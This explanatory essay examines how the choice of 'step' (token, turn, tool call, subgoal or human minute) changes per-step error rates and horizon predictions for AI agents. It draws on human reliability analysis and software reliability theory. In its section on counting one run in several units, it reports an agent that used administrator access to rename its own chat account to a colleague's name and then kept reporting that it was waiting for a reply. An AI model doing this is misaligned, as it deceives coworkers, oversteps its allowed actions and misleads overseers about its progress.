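# Defining a step when measuring the length of AI agent tasks

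## The per-step error model and the unit it leaves open

The per-step error model is a simple mathematical explanation of why AI agents fail at long tasks. It assumes that a task consists of n steps and that the agent has the same probability p of getting each one right. If a single wrong step spoils the task, the agent completes it with probability p^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Engineers use the model to predict how reliable a product will be, and researchers use it to estimate, from an AI system's accuracy on short problems, how long a task it can handle. The model doesn't define a step, which could be anything from a fragment of a word to an afternoon of programming. The choice of step changes both p and n.

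### Agents and their parts

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by acting as well as writing, for example by searching files, running programs or operating a website. The model can only produce tokens, so it needs a scaffold, the software around it that builds its prompts, runs its tools and decides when a run ends. Many authors call this a harness. A tool call is one request by the model to run a program, a search, a file operation or some other service.

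*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold puts the user's request and its own instructions into a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call.

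A turn is one call to the model and its reply, which may contain several actions or none. Companies use the word differently, however. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's developer documentation, a turn is a single round trip through the loop. *The agent loop*, GitHub's documentation for its programming agent, also ties each pass through the loop to exactly one model call.

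An example from Anthropic shows how much the counts can differ. An agent has to fix a bug in a login system. It runs the tests and sees failures, then opens two files, then edits one and runs the tests again, and finally reports that they pass. Anthropic counts four turns, the last of which contains only text. The same repair contains five tool calls, and in Bolin's usage it is one turn.

### The model and its assumptions

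The formula follows from the rule that the probability of independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities. With n steps and the same p for each, the product is p^n. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) assumes that someone chooses a decomposition of the task into N steps, that each step fails independently with probability ε, and that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is correct. Success then has probability (1 − ε)^N. For small ε this is close to e^(−εN), so it depends almost entirely on the product of the error rate and the number of steps. The proof takes the decomposition as an input and gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing the task over another.

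Independence is a strong assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a two-step agent whose steps both depend on the same fair coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a success rate of one half and the agent completes the task half the time, but multiplying the two rates gives one quarter. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the rates and their product are the same, but the agent never completes the task.

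Part of this problem goes away if the per-step error rate is defined as the chance that a step goes wrong given that every earlier step went right. Multiplying the corresponding success rates then gives the exact probability that every step succeeds, by the chain rule of probability, even when the steps depend on one another. In the case where both steps need heads, the first succeeds with probability one half and the second is then certain to succeed, so the product is one half. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write this general form in terms of the hazard, which is the rate of failure per unit of length at a given point in a task, given no failure so far. The p^n model is the special case in which the hazard is constant.

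*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) mistakenly presents the formula as an upper bound on success, arguing that an error which makes the next step harder can only reduce the success rate. But if the error rate is conditional on no earlier errors, what happens after the first error cannot affect the success rate, because the run has already failed. If the error rate is an average over all steps, clustered errors leave more runs error-free than the formula predicts.

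The model also assumes that an agent never recovers from an error, but real agents often do. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a programming agent, in which edits by the model GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. These figures show that the agent can recover and that its chance of success is related to whether an earlier edit failed, though some of the drop may arise because edits fail more often on harder tasks.

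Wang and colleagues use a calculation with invented numbers to show how much recovery can change the outcome. An agent in a clean state has a 3% chance per step of making an error, and an agent carrying an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without recovery, the agent is still clean after 100 steps about 5% of the time, matching p^n for p = 0.97. If it makes errors at the same rate but also has a 25% chance per step of repairing an outstanding error, it ends clean about 60% of the time.

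### The horizon formula

The model also works in reverse. Fix a success rate s, and ask how many steps a task can have before the agent's chance of completing it falls to s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a modern statement of this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and call n the horizon length. At s = 0.5, an agent with p = 0.99 has a horizon of ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps, and an agent with p = 0.999 has a horizon of about 693. Raising p by less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times longer because the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, which falls by a factor of ten. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon. At s = 0.8, the agent with p = 0.99 has a horizon of only about 22 steps.

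The model gives task length in the same unit as the per-step error rate. A length of 69 steps is a short paragraph of English if each step is a token, but it may be a sizeable piece of programming if each step is a tool call.

### Error rates without a unit

Popular versions of the argument tend not to define what counts as a step. *The 95% Reliability Illusion* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, calculates that a success rate of 95% per step becomes 60% over ten steps, 36% over twenty and 21% over thirty. The arithmetic is right, but the post's "steps in a pipeline" could be model calls, tool calls or whole stages of a job. Computer Weekly quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on an AI model with a 1% error rate that plans over 5,000 steps. He compares the growth of the error to compound interest and concludes that the chance of a correct answer becomes random. The formula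 gives a far lower chance, less than one in a billion trillion. Whether the formula applies depends on what the 5,000 steps are and whether the 1% error rate was measured on the same kind of step, and Hassabis specifies neither in the quoted remark.

Even for a task as small as Anthropic's bug repair, the predicted success rate depends on what counts as a step. Suppose that an agent is "95% reliable per step". If a step is a turn, the per-step error model predicts that the agent completes the four-turn repair 81% of the time. If a step is a tool call, the prediction for five calls is 77%. If a step is a turn in Bolin's sense, the whole repair is one step and the prediction is 95%. At most one of these predictions can match the agent's record on such repairs.

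Research papers usually define a step, but their definitions differ. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of programming agents, defines a step as one agent turn with one piece of reasoning and one action. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which is about locating the decisive error in a failed run, a step contains the agent's reasoning, its action or the environment's response. On one reading of that definition, a single cycle of reasoning, acting and receiving a result is three steps, but it is one step under the definition in *Failure as a Process*. An error rate per step from one paper therefore cannot be used in a formula with a step count from the other.

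### One run counted in several units

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with its own chat system, file storage and code repositories, and set agents 175 office and programming tasks inside it. Wang and colleagues examine one run from this environment. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. (Xu and colleagues list a similar shortcut among common failures, but in their description the agent renamed another user.)

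The length of this run depends on the unit:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Logged events | 201 |
| Agent actions | 98 |
| Elapsed time | 22 minutes |
| Changes to outside systems | 2 |
| Required outcomes reached | 0 of 2 |

The two changes to outside systems were the renamed account and the misdirected message, and Wang and colleagues regard these as the part of the run that matters. Suppose these changes are the errors and the waiting is only their consequence. The error rate is then 1% if each of the 201 events counts as a step, 2% if only the 98 actions count, and 100% if only the two outside changes count. A single run is too little to estimate a per-step error rate, and a strict count would stop at the first error, but the example shows how much the rate depends on what counts as a step.

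Other benchmarks are long by other measures. Wang and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple. They conclude that no single step count defines a long task. Instead, they consider whether the outcome depends on keeping information, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. This is a reasonable way to recognise a long task, but it doesn't give a value for n.

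### Required and realized length

Even with the unit fixed, n can mean two things. Required length is the number of steps a correct solution needs, which is set before any run. Realized length is the number of steps an agent took in a particular run, including detours and repeats. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task's horizon in the required sense, as a property of the task and its environment, not of the system attempting it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task that needs twenty operations but takes eighty because the agent keeps failing and retrying.

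At p = 0.99, p^n gives 82% for twenty steps and 45% for eighty, the realized length. Only the calculation with twenty is a prediction, because the realized length is unknown until the run ends. Using eighty also counts the errors twice, because they have already made the run longer. A chart of success against realized length may show long runs failing more often simply because failing agents take more steps.

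Xu and colleagues' results show that the bias can go in either direction. Their models, most from 2024 and early 2025, all attempted the same tasks, so the required lengths were the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 27 turns per task and completed 30% of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 40 turns and completed 11%, partly because it sometimes got stuck in a loop or explored aimlessly. GPT-4o averaged about 15 turns and completed 9%, and Xu and colleagues noticed that it tended to stop early on tasks it could not complete. Realized length therefore reflects both the difficulty of the task and how the agent behaves when it is failing.

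### The candidate units

Five kinds of unit are in common use:

- **Tokens.** The computer scientist Yann LeCun used them in a 2023 argument that errors must accumulate in models that write one token at a time.
- **Turns.** Xu and colleagues use them when they define an agent's number of steps as its total number of calls to the model.
- **Tool calls and other environment actions.** Wang and colleagues use this unit when they count 98 agent actions in the renamed-account run.
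- **Subgoals.** Xu and colleagues divide each task into checkpoints, or intermediate milestones, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* applies a similar idea to puzzles by taking the length of the solution as n.
- **Human time.** METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs for a task to calculate an AI system's time horizon, the human time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

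## How the choice of unit changes the fitted error rate

Each of these units gives a different n for the same task, so anyone who fits the model to the same record of successes and failures gets a different p as well. Fitting here means finding the p that reproduces the observed success rate: if an agent completes a share s of tasks of length n, then p = s^(1/n). Sometimes the new p exactly makes up for the new n, and the model's predictions stay the same. In other cases two units predict different success rates for the next task. Which of these happens depends on how one unit converts into the other. In the examples below, the agent's behaviour stays the same and only the counting changes. (Experiments that make an agent do more or less work in each step are a separate matter, because they change the behaviour too.)

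### A constant conversion

If a task takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, it completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.366. If the steps are grouped into bundles of ten, a bundle succeeds only if all ten of its steps do, which has probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The probability that all ten bundles succeed is (0.99^10)^10, which is again about 0.366.

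The same holds for any fixed conversion. If every large unit contains k small ones, the success rate per large unit is p^k and the task contains n/k large units, so the success rate for the whole task is still (p^k)^(n/k) = p^n. This agent's 50% horizon is also the same amount of work in either unit, 69 steps or 6.9 bundles.

Two engineers using different units could therefore report error rates of 1% and 9.6% for the same agent on the same task, and both would be right. The rates can't be interpreted without their units, but they lead to identical predictions.

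If the hazard is constant, a bundle of ten steps has exactly ten times the hazard of one step. The hazard per step is −ln(p), where p is the probability of completing the step without error, so p = 0.99 gives a hazard of 0.01005. The error rate grows by less than a factor of ten. An error rate of 1% per step becomes 9.6% per bundle, and 10% becomes 65%. The hazard and the error rate are nearly equal when the error rate is small.

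Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay about METR's data, applies this reasoning to human time. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, its predicted success rate depends only on the task's total minutes. An hour-long task gets the same prediction whether an analyst treats it as one piece, as six ten-minute pieces, or as a 20-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. This is an advantage of the constant-hazard model, but it applies only to different ways of dividing the same minutes and doesn't show that minutes and tool calls would give the same answer.

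### A conversion that varies between tasks

Tool calls and tokens are not interchangeable units because the number of tokens per call varies. One call may follow a single line of text and another may follow a long program. Suppose correct solutions to tasks A and B each need 20 tool calls, but A needs 2,000 tokens and B needs 20,000. Suppose also that an agent completes A 90% of the time and B 35% of the time.

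| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 20 | 20 |
| Tokens | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Success rate | 90% | 35% |
| Fitted error rate per 1,000 tokens | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Fitted error rate per tool call | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Task A contains two blocks of 1,000 tokens, so the agent's success rate per block is 0.9^(1/2), or 0.949. Task B contains twenty blocks, and its success rate per block, 0.35^(1/20), is also 0.949. The agent is therefore equally reliable per token on both tasks, and it fails more often on B because B is longer. If the unit is a call instead, the tasks are equally long and the agent's error rate per call is ten times as high on B.

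The two models make different predictions for a third task, which needs 10 calls and 20,000 tokens. The token model predicts a success rate of 35%, the same as for B. Using the call model requires first combining two very different error rates. Averaging the two hazards gives 0.029 per call and a predicted success rate of about 75%. Pooling all the runs instead gives a success rate of 62.5% for 20 calls, and therefore 79% for 10. Even B's error rate alone, the higher of the two, gives 59%, so no average of the call rates produces a prediction close to 35%.

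Running the agent 20 times on the third task would distinguish the two models. The token model predicts about 7 successes and the call model about 15, and either count would typically vary by about 2 by chance. For now, the evidence for tokens is thin because it consists of one match between two tasks. The agent may fail more often on B for a reason that has little to do with tokens, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

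The example also does not show that tokens are the better unit in general. If the agent had completed both tasks 90% of the time, the fitted error rate would be 0.5% per call on both, but 5.1% per 1,000 tokens on task A and 0.5% on task B.

### Defining length by the success rate

Since the fit depends on the unit, it is tempting to look for a unit that makes the fit good. Such a unit always exists. Let S(t) be an agent's success rate on tasks of length t, in any unit, and suppose that S falls smoothly from 1 as t grows. Define a new length

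u = −ln S(t).

Then S = e^(−u), an exponential curve with a constant hazard of 1 per unit of u. Doubling u squares the success rate, as the per-step error model requires. This result holds for any agent that does worse on longer tasks.

For example, the curve S(t) = 1/(1 + t/60), with t in minutes of human time, is a simple case of the log-logistic curve, the type that METR's researchers fitted to their results. It also comes close to two figures that Forethought quotes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025: a 50% success rate at 59 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes.

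| Human time | Success rate | Exponential through the 60-minute point | New length u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% | 0.22 |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 240 minutes | 20% | 6% | 1.61 |

When length is measured in minutes, the curve is not exponential. The exponential that matches it at one hour predicts a success rate of 6% at four hours, but the actual rate is 20%. In the new unit the fit is perfect, because the four-hour task is only 2.3 times as long as the one-hour task. But the new lengths are calculated from the same success rates the model is fitted to, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the model.

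A good exponential fit is evidence of a constant hazard per unit only if the unit was chosen independently of the agent's results. Human time meets this condition because it comes from timing people. Forethought finds that an exponential fits METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two. This gives some support to a constant hazard per human minute, though the essay compares the curves without a formal statistical test and calls its results suggestive.

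A milder version of the same circularity arises when a researcher tries tokens, then calls, then calls weighted by output length, and reports whichever gives the straightest line on a logarithmic plot. The more units the researcher tries, the weaker the final fit is as evidence. Later evidence can still support a unit chosen this way if the unit predicts success on new tasks or for new agents.

Let S₁ be one agent's success rate on a task and S₂ a new agent's success rate on the same task. If the task's length is defined as u = −ln S₁, the first agent has a constant hazard by construction. The new agent has a constant hazard in the same unit if and only if S₂ = e^(−cu) for some fixed number c, which means that the ratio ln S₂ / ln S₁ must be the same on every task. Statisticians call this proportional hazards.

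| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Agent 2 | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| Ratio of logarithms, agent 2 to agent 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Agent 3 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Ratio of logarithms, agent 3 to agent 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Agents 1 and 2 can share a unit, in which agent 2 has twice the hazard, but agents 1 and 3 cannot. Agent 3 is about twice as likely as agent 1 to fail on task 1 and equally likely to fail on task 3, so no assignment of lengths to the three tasks gives both agents a constant hazard. This test requires only success rates on a common set of tasks, not a unit. It needs many runs because the ratio becomes unreliable when an agent succeeds almost always or almost never. Two agents that are good at different things will fail the test, and the same problem arises when a unit based on human effort is applied to AI systems.

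The distinction between changing the hazard and changing the length also matters for interpreting progress. Forethought states that cutting the hazard by a factor of k at every point lengthens every time horizon by a factor of k, whatever the shape of the curve. In general, this is true only if the hazard is constant. Halving the hazard at every point replaces the success rate with its square root. On the example curve, this moves the 50% horizon from 60 minutes to 180, a factor of 3, and the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to about 34, a factor of 2.25. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, about every seven months, and Forethought uses the rule to conclude that the hazard must have halved at that pace at all lengths. This follows if the hazard is constant to begin with, but not from the matching paces alone.

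### Pooling different kinds of task

When the conversion between units varies across tasks, pooling the results also changes the shape of the success curve. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of light and heavy tasks at every length. Light tasks use 100 tokens per call, like task A, and heavy tasks use 1,000, like task B. The agent has the same constant hazard per token on both. A researcher who doesn't record tokens plots success against the number of calls.

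| Tool calls | Light tasks | Heavy tasks | All tasks | Exponential through the 20-call point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 59% | 77% | 79% |
| 20 | 90% | 35% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 40 | 81% | 12% | 47% | 39% |
| 80 | 66% | 2% | 34% | 15% |
| 160 | 43% | less than 0.1% | 22% | 2% |

The success rate for each kind of task follows an exact exponential, but the average of the two does not. At 160 calls the agent completes about ten times as many tasks as the fitted exponential predicts, because the heavy tasks fail early and almost all the successes at long lengths are light tasks with a low error rate per call. The apparent hazard falls from 2.9% per call, the average of the two kinds, to about 0.6% by 80 calls.

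If each kind of task follows its own exponential, its success rate at 40 calls is the square of its success rate at 20. The pooled success rate at 40 calls is then the average of these squares, while a single exponential through the pooled rate at 20 calls predicts the square of the average. The pooled rate exceeds the prediction by exactly the variance of the success rates at 20 calls, so the two can match only if that variance is zero. Here the rates at 20 calls are 0.9 and 0.35, with a variance of 0.076, so the pooled rate at 40 calls is 47% and the prediction is 39%.

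In this example, the agent neither becomes more reliable as it gets further into a task nor learns to recover from mistakes, although the pooled curve alone could suggest either. In METR's data, human success rates fell to about 50% at 1.5 hours and were still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would have brought them down to about 6%. This slower decline may mean that people are better than AI agents at correcting mistakes, but Forethought points out that it could also come from pooling people of different ability, because a mixture of exponentials falls more slowly than any single exponential.

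The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon doesn't distinguish between a noisy exponential, a hazard that really falls, and a constant hazard in some other unit. Under a constant hazard, the ratio should be 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 0.25, a difference that Forethought considers within the noise. The mixture of light and heavy tasks also gives a ratio of about 0.25, with an 80% horizon of 8.4 calls and a 50% horizon of 34.3.

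The pooled curve falls slowly here because the benchmark has the same mix of tasks at every length. If heavy tasks were more common at longer lengths, the curve could fall faster than an exponential. For example, with only light tasks at 10 calls and only heavy tasks at 40, the success rate would drop from 95% to 12%, and the agent would appear to become less reliable as tasks went on.

### What the model asks of a unit

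These cases show what a unit must be like for p^n to work as a prediction. There are four requirements.

The unit must be additive when tasks are joined. Suppose an agent has to complete one task of length a and then another of length b, and the first doesn't affect the second. It succeeds at both with probability S(a)S(b). If success depends only on total length, this must equal S(a + b). The exponential is the only steadily falling curve with this property, so the formula makes sense only if lengths add up. The number of tool calls is additive, but the number of different tools isn't, because two tasks that both use a search tool need only one search tool between them.

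The length must also be fixed before the run, which rules out realized length and u = −ln S, since the latter depends entirely on the agent's results. Required length meets this condition, but it can still be counted in different units. Chen and colleagues, for example, define a horizon as the number of "sequential decisions, actions, or environment interactions" that a task requires, and these three counts can differ.

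Comparing agents' error rates per step is meaningful only if a task counts as the same number of steps for every agent, so that each rate refers to the same amount of work. Suppose one agent makes 20 calls on a task and gets each right 98% of the time, while another makes 40 smaller calls and gets each right 99% of the time. The second agent has half the error rate per call, but both complete the task about 67% of the time.

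Finally, every unit must be equally risky. Suppose a task has ten calls, of which nine always succeed and one fails 10% of the time. The agent completes the task 90% of the time, so the fitted error rate is about 1% per call, although no single call has that rate. The model then predicts a success rate of about 95% for any five of the calls, but the true rate is 90% if the five include the risky call and 100% if they don't.

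A researcher can meet the first three requirements by choosing a suitable definition, but only data can show whether every unit is equally risky, because that depends on the agent and its tasks. One check is to sort tasks of the same length in the chosen unit by some other measure. If the unit is sound, success rates should be about equal across that measure. The tool call fails this check on tasks A and B, because both take 20 calls but the agent completes one far more often than the other.

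### Task decomposition in human reliability analysis

Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier when they tried to predict human error in nuclear power plants. Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to make mistakes that disable a plant's safety systems. Its best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia Laboratories. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes the method in detail.

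An analyst using THERP divides a job into small pieces of behaviour, such as reading a meter or closing a valve, and looks up or estimates an error probability for each. The analyst then arranges the pieces in a branching diagram and multiplies the probabilities along each path. After the first branch, every probability is conditional on what has already happened, as in the general form of the per-step error model. Swain and Guttmann define an error probability as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. They previously called this the "human error rate", but dropped the term because some readers assumed that a rate must be per unit of time.

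Analysts divide the job into pieces small enough to match existing data, but the match is rarely exact. An error probability applies to a piece of work of a particular size. According to the handbook, if the only data come from people reading six-digit numbers and the operator has to read three-digit numbers, the data will overstate the operator's error probability.

Swain and Guttmann also caution against adding up the probabilities of small pieces to get the probability for a large one, because human actions usually affect one another. For example, suppose a technician calibrates two gauges and has a 5% chance of error on each in isolation. The chance of an error on the second gauge might be 20% after an error on the first, and about 4% after a success. The chance of getting both right is then 91%, almost the same as if the two were independent, but the chance of getting both wrong is 1%,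 four times as high as independence would imply.

In some parts of a plant, any one error causes a failure, as in the per-step error model. But safety systems often have backups, so a failure requires several errors together, such as a wrong setting and an inspector who misses it. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Boring, 2014) explains that treating small tasks as separate events raises the calculated risk in the first case and lowers it in the second. Suppose an analyst gives every event an error probability of 1%, whatever its size. Splitting one event into five raises the risk to 4.9% if any error is enough. Splitting it into two lowers the risk to 0.01% if both errors must occur. The risk changes only because the analyst changed n without adjusting p, since the operator's work is the same.

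A European exercise in the 1980s showed how large this effect could be. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part. Boring describes three phases. In the first, each team chose which human failures to analyse, which made the results hard to compare. In the second, the organisers gave every team the same failures, but the estimates still varied widely. Teams that divided the work more finely got lower error probabilities, which the organisers considered unrealistically low because the teams had not accounted properly for dependence between tasks. Much of the disagreement disappeared only in the third phase, when the organisers also prescribed the division into tasks and a common diagram.

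Boring proposes breaking a job down far enough to find the possible errors, then grouping all the tasks that bear on the same piece of hardware or the same safety outcome. This grouped event becomes the unit for calculating probabilities. Its boundaries come from the plant's design, so an analyst can't move them to get a preferred number.

Grouping steps into a larger unit requires combining their error probabilities into one. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, found no clear guidance on how to do this. They simulated a nuclear plant losing its power supply and calculated an error probability for each step of the operators' procedures. The first phase of the emergency contained about 25 tasks. They tried using the average, median and maximum of the tasks' error probabilities as the probability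 for the whole phase, and all three were about 0.28%.

The per-step error model would give a very different answer of about 7% (1 − 0.9972^25), if the 25 tasks were independent and any error spoiled the phase. This is probably too high, since operators can correct some errors and others have no consequences. But an average can understate the risk, because it gives the same answer for five tasks as for fifty. Boring and colleagues present their approach as a first attempt and call for other ways of combining the probabilities.

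### Execution time and calendar time in software

Early software reliability models from the 1970s measured the time until a program failed in calendar time. John Musa of Bell Laboratories argued that a program is exposed to failure only while a computer is running it. In *A theory of software reliability and its application* (1975), he therefore based his model on execution time, the time a processor spends running the program.

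A program's failure rate per calendar day can vary widely with how long it runs each day. If a program has a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour of execution, a customer who runs it for one hour a day faces a hazard of 0.01 per day, and a customer who runs it for ten hours a day faces a hazard of 0.1 per day. Musa's later overview, *Software Reliability Modeling*, includes sample results from a project with 136 failures during about 25 hours of execution, spread over 96 days of testing. The program ran for an average of about a quarter of an hour per day.

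Managers still needed calendar dates for their schedules, so Musa built a separate model relating execution time to calendar time through the process of finding and fixing faults. This separated how often the program fails while it runs from how much running a team can fit into a week. *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability* (Musa, 1979) then tested most of the theory's assumptions against data from development projects and from software in use at a computation centre.

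An hour of execution time in testing can put a program under more strain than an hour in ordinary use, so a failure rate measured in testing doesn't apply directly to ordinary use. Musa's overview adjusts for this with a "test compression factor", the amount of ordinary operation that an hour of testing represents. Musa could calculate the factor in theory, but in practice had to estimate it from a similar project tested under similar conditions.

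## Counting tokens

For a language model, the closest equivalent of Musa's execution time is the number of tokens it writes, because the model normally runs once per token. Tokens are also the easiest unit to count, since providers log them automatically and usually charge by them. Nobody has to read a transcript and judge where one step ends and the next begins. Token counts can be added when tasks are joined, and they apply equally to an essay, a proof and a tool call.

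### LeCun's argument

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and base each one on the tokens before it. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this makes their long answers unreliable. The slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, show all possible token sequences as a tree, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If any given token has probability e of taking the model out of the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but argued that only a model that doesn't write token by token could avoid the exponential decline.

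Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the same assumptions for tokens that the per-step error model makes for steps. The error probability e must be the same for every token, and the model must never recover from an error. As with steps, errors don't have to be independent, because e is the probability of an error given that every earlier token is correct.

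Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, then corrects it to 102. If the smaller tree contains only flawless texts, the model left it at 112, and (1 − e)^n is the probability of a flawless text, not of a correct final answer. If the tree contains every text that ends in the right answer, the model never left it. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter similarly objected that a model's probability of error can rise and then fall when it reasons in writing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a mathematical theory of how quality declines with length, excludes this possibility by assuming that later tokens never undo an error.

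Miranda proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model that allows recovery, where the success rate need not fall towards zero. If a language model has a 0.1% chance per token of going off track and a 1% chance per token of returning, its chance of being on track levels off at about 91%. Without recovery, that chance falls to 0.7% after 5,000 tokens.

### Tokenizers and bytes

A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens, and different models use different ones. Suppose one model's tokenizer divides a text into 1,000 tokens and another's into 800. If the first model has an error rate of 0.1% per token and the second has a rate of 0.125%, each gets the whole text right 37% of the time.

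For a single text, the token counts from two tokenizers differ by a fixed ratio, so one can easily be converted to the other. But the ratio varies between texts. A tokenizer with a vocabulary built mainly from English splits other languages into more and shorter tokens, so a comparison of error rates per token that is fair in English may be unfair in Hindi.

Researchers face a similar problem when they compare how well models predict text. The usual measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that came next. Average loss per token makes models with short tokens look better, because short pieces are easier to predict. The total loss over a text doesn't have this bias, so researchers divide it by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. If the text above takes up 4,000 bytes, an average loss of 2.4 bits over 1,000 tokens and an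 average loss of 3 bits over 800 tokens both come to 0.6 bits per byte.

The same conversion works for hazards. Both models above have a total hazard of about 1 over the text, or 0.25 per 1,000 bytes. Bytes aren't perfectly neutral, since a Hindi letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding and an English letter takes one. A larger problem is that when models write their own answers, one may use five times as many bytes as another for the same task. This doesn't affect loss, because researchers calculate it on a fixed text, which has the same number of bytes for every model.

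### Verbosity and hidden reasoning

If e stays the same, LeCun's formula implies that shorter answers are more likely to be correct, so halving the length of an answer should raise a success rate of 80% to 89%. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested this kind of prediction by varying the length of the output format in small models that translate requests into a structured form. One format was half as long as another and did equally well with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A third format only renamed the elements of a longer one, and its accuracy on the same model was 10.6 percentage points lower. Across four formats, removing tokens tended to lower accuracy slightly, but the effect was clear in only one of ten comparisons.

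Extra tokens can even improve accuracy. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply long numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place. With these extra tokens, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt.

Hidden reasoning is a more extreme case. Many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and providers often show users only a summary. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to look up one word after another and keep a running total of the numbers. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four of these operations in a single reply. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed over 2,100.

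Reasoning makes the fitted error rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it answers a question in 50 tokens, and 90% of the time when it first writes 4,950 tokens of reasoning. Its error rate without reasoning is 1% per token, and at that rate a 5,000-token reply would almost never be correct. With reasoning, the fitted rate is 0.002% per token if all the tokens count and 0.2% if only the visible answer counts. Counting only the answer ignores most of the model's work, but counting the reasoning as well makes n a realized length, because the amount of reasoning depends on the model.

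### Forced tokens and equivalent tokens

A single value of e also treats every token as equally risky. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B's predictions for each of more than a million tokens it wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two. For 50.64% of the tokens, entropy was below 0.01, which means the model gave its most likely token a probability of at least 99.8%. Only 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672. The most predictable tokens were often word endings and pieces of formulas, while the least predictable included "however", "suppose" and "wait".

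Uncertainty is a poor guide to risk, however, because many continuations can be correct. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "company" and "company's". Entropy is high, but the choice makes little difference to the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning the solution.

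LeCun's tree allows for many correct continuations, which makes e hard to measure. Comparing a model's answer with a reference text would count harmless differences as errors, and the model's own probabilities don't show which tokens are harmful. Therefore, e can't be read directly from logs, as n can.

### The key-token reply

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that errors concentrate at a small share of tokens. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and n − k others. The probability of a correct answer is then approximately

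(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. They argue that e_non approaches zero as the text provides more context, and that k grows more slowly than n.

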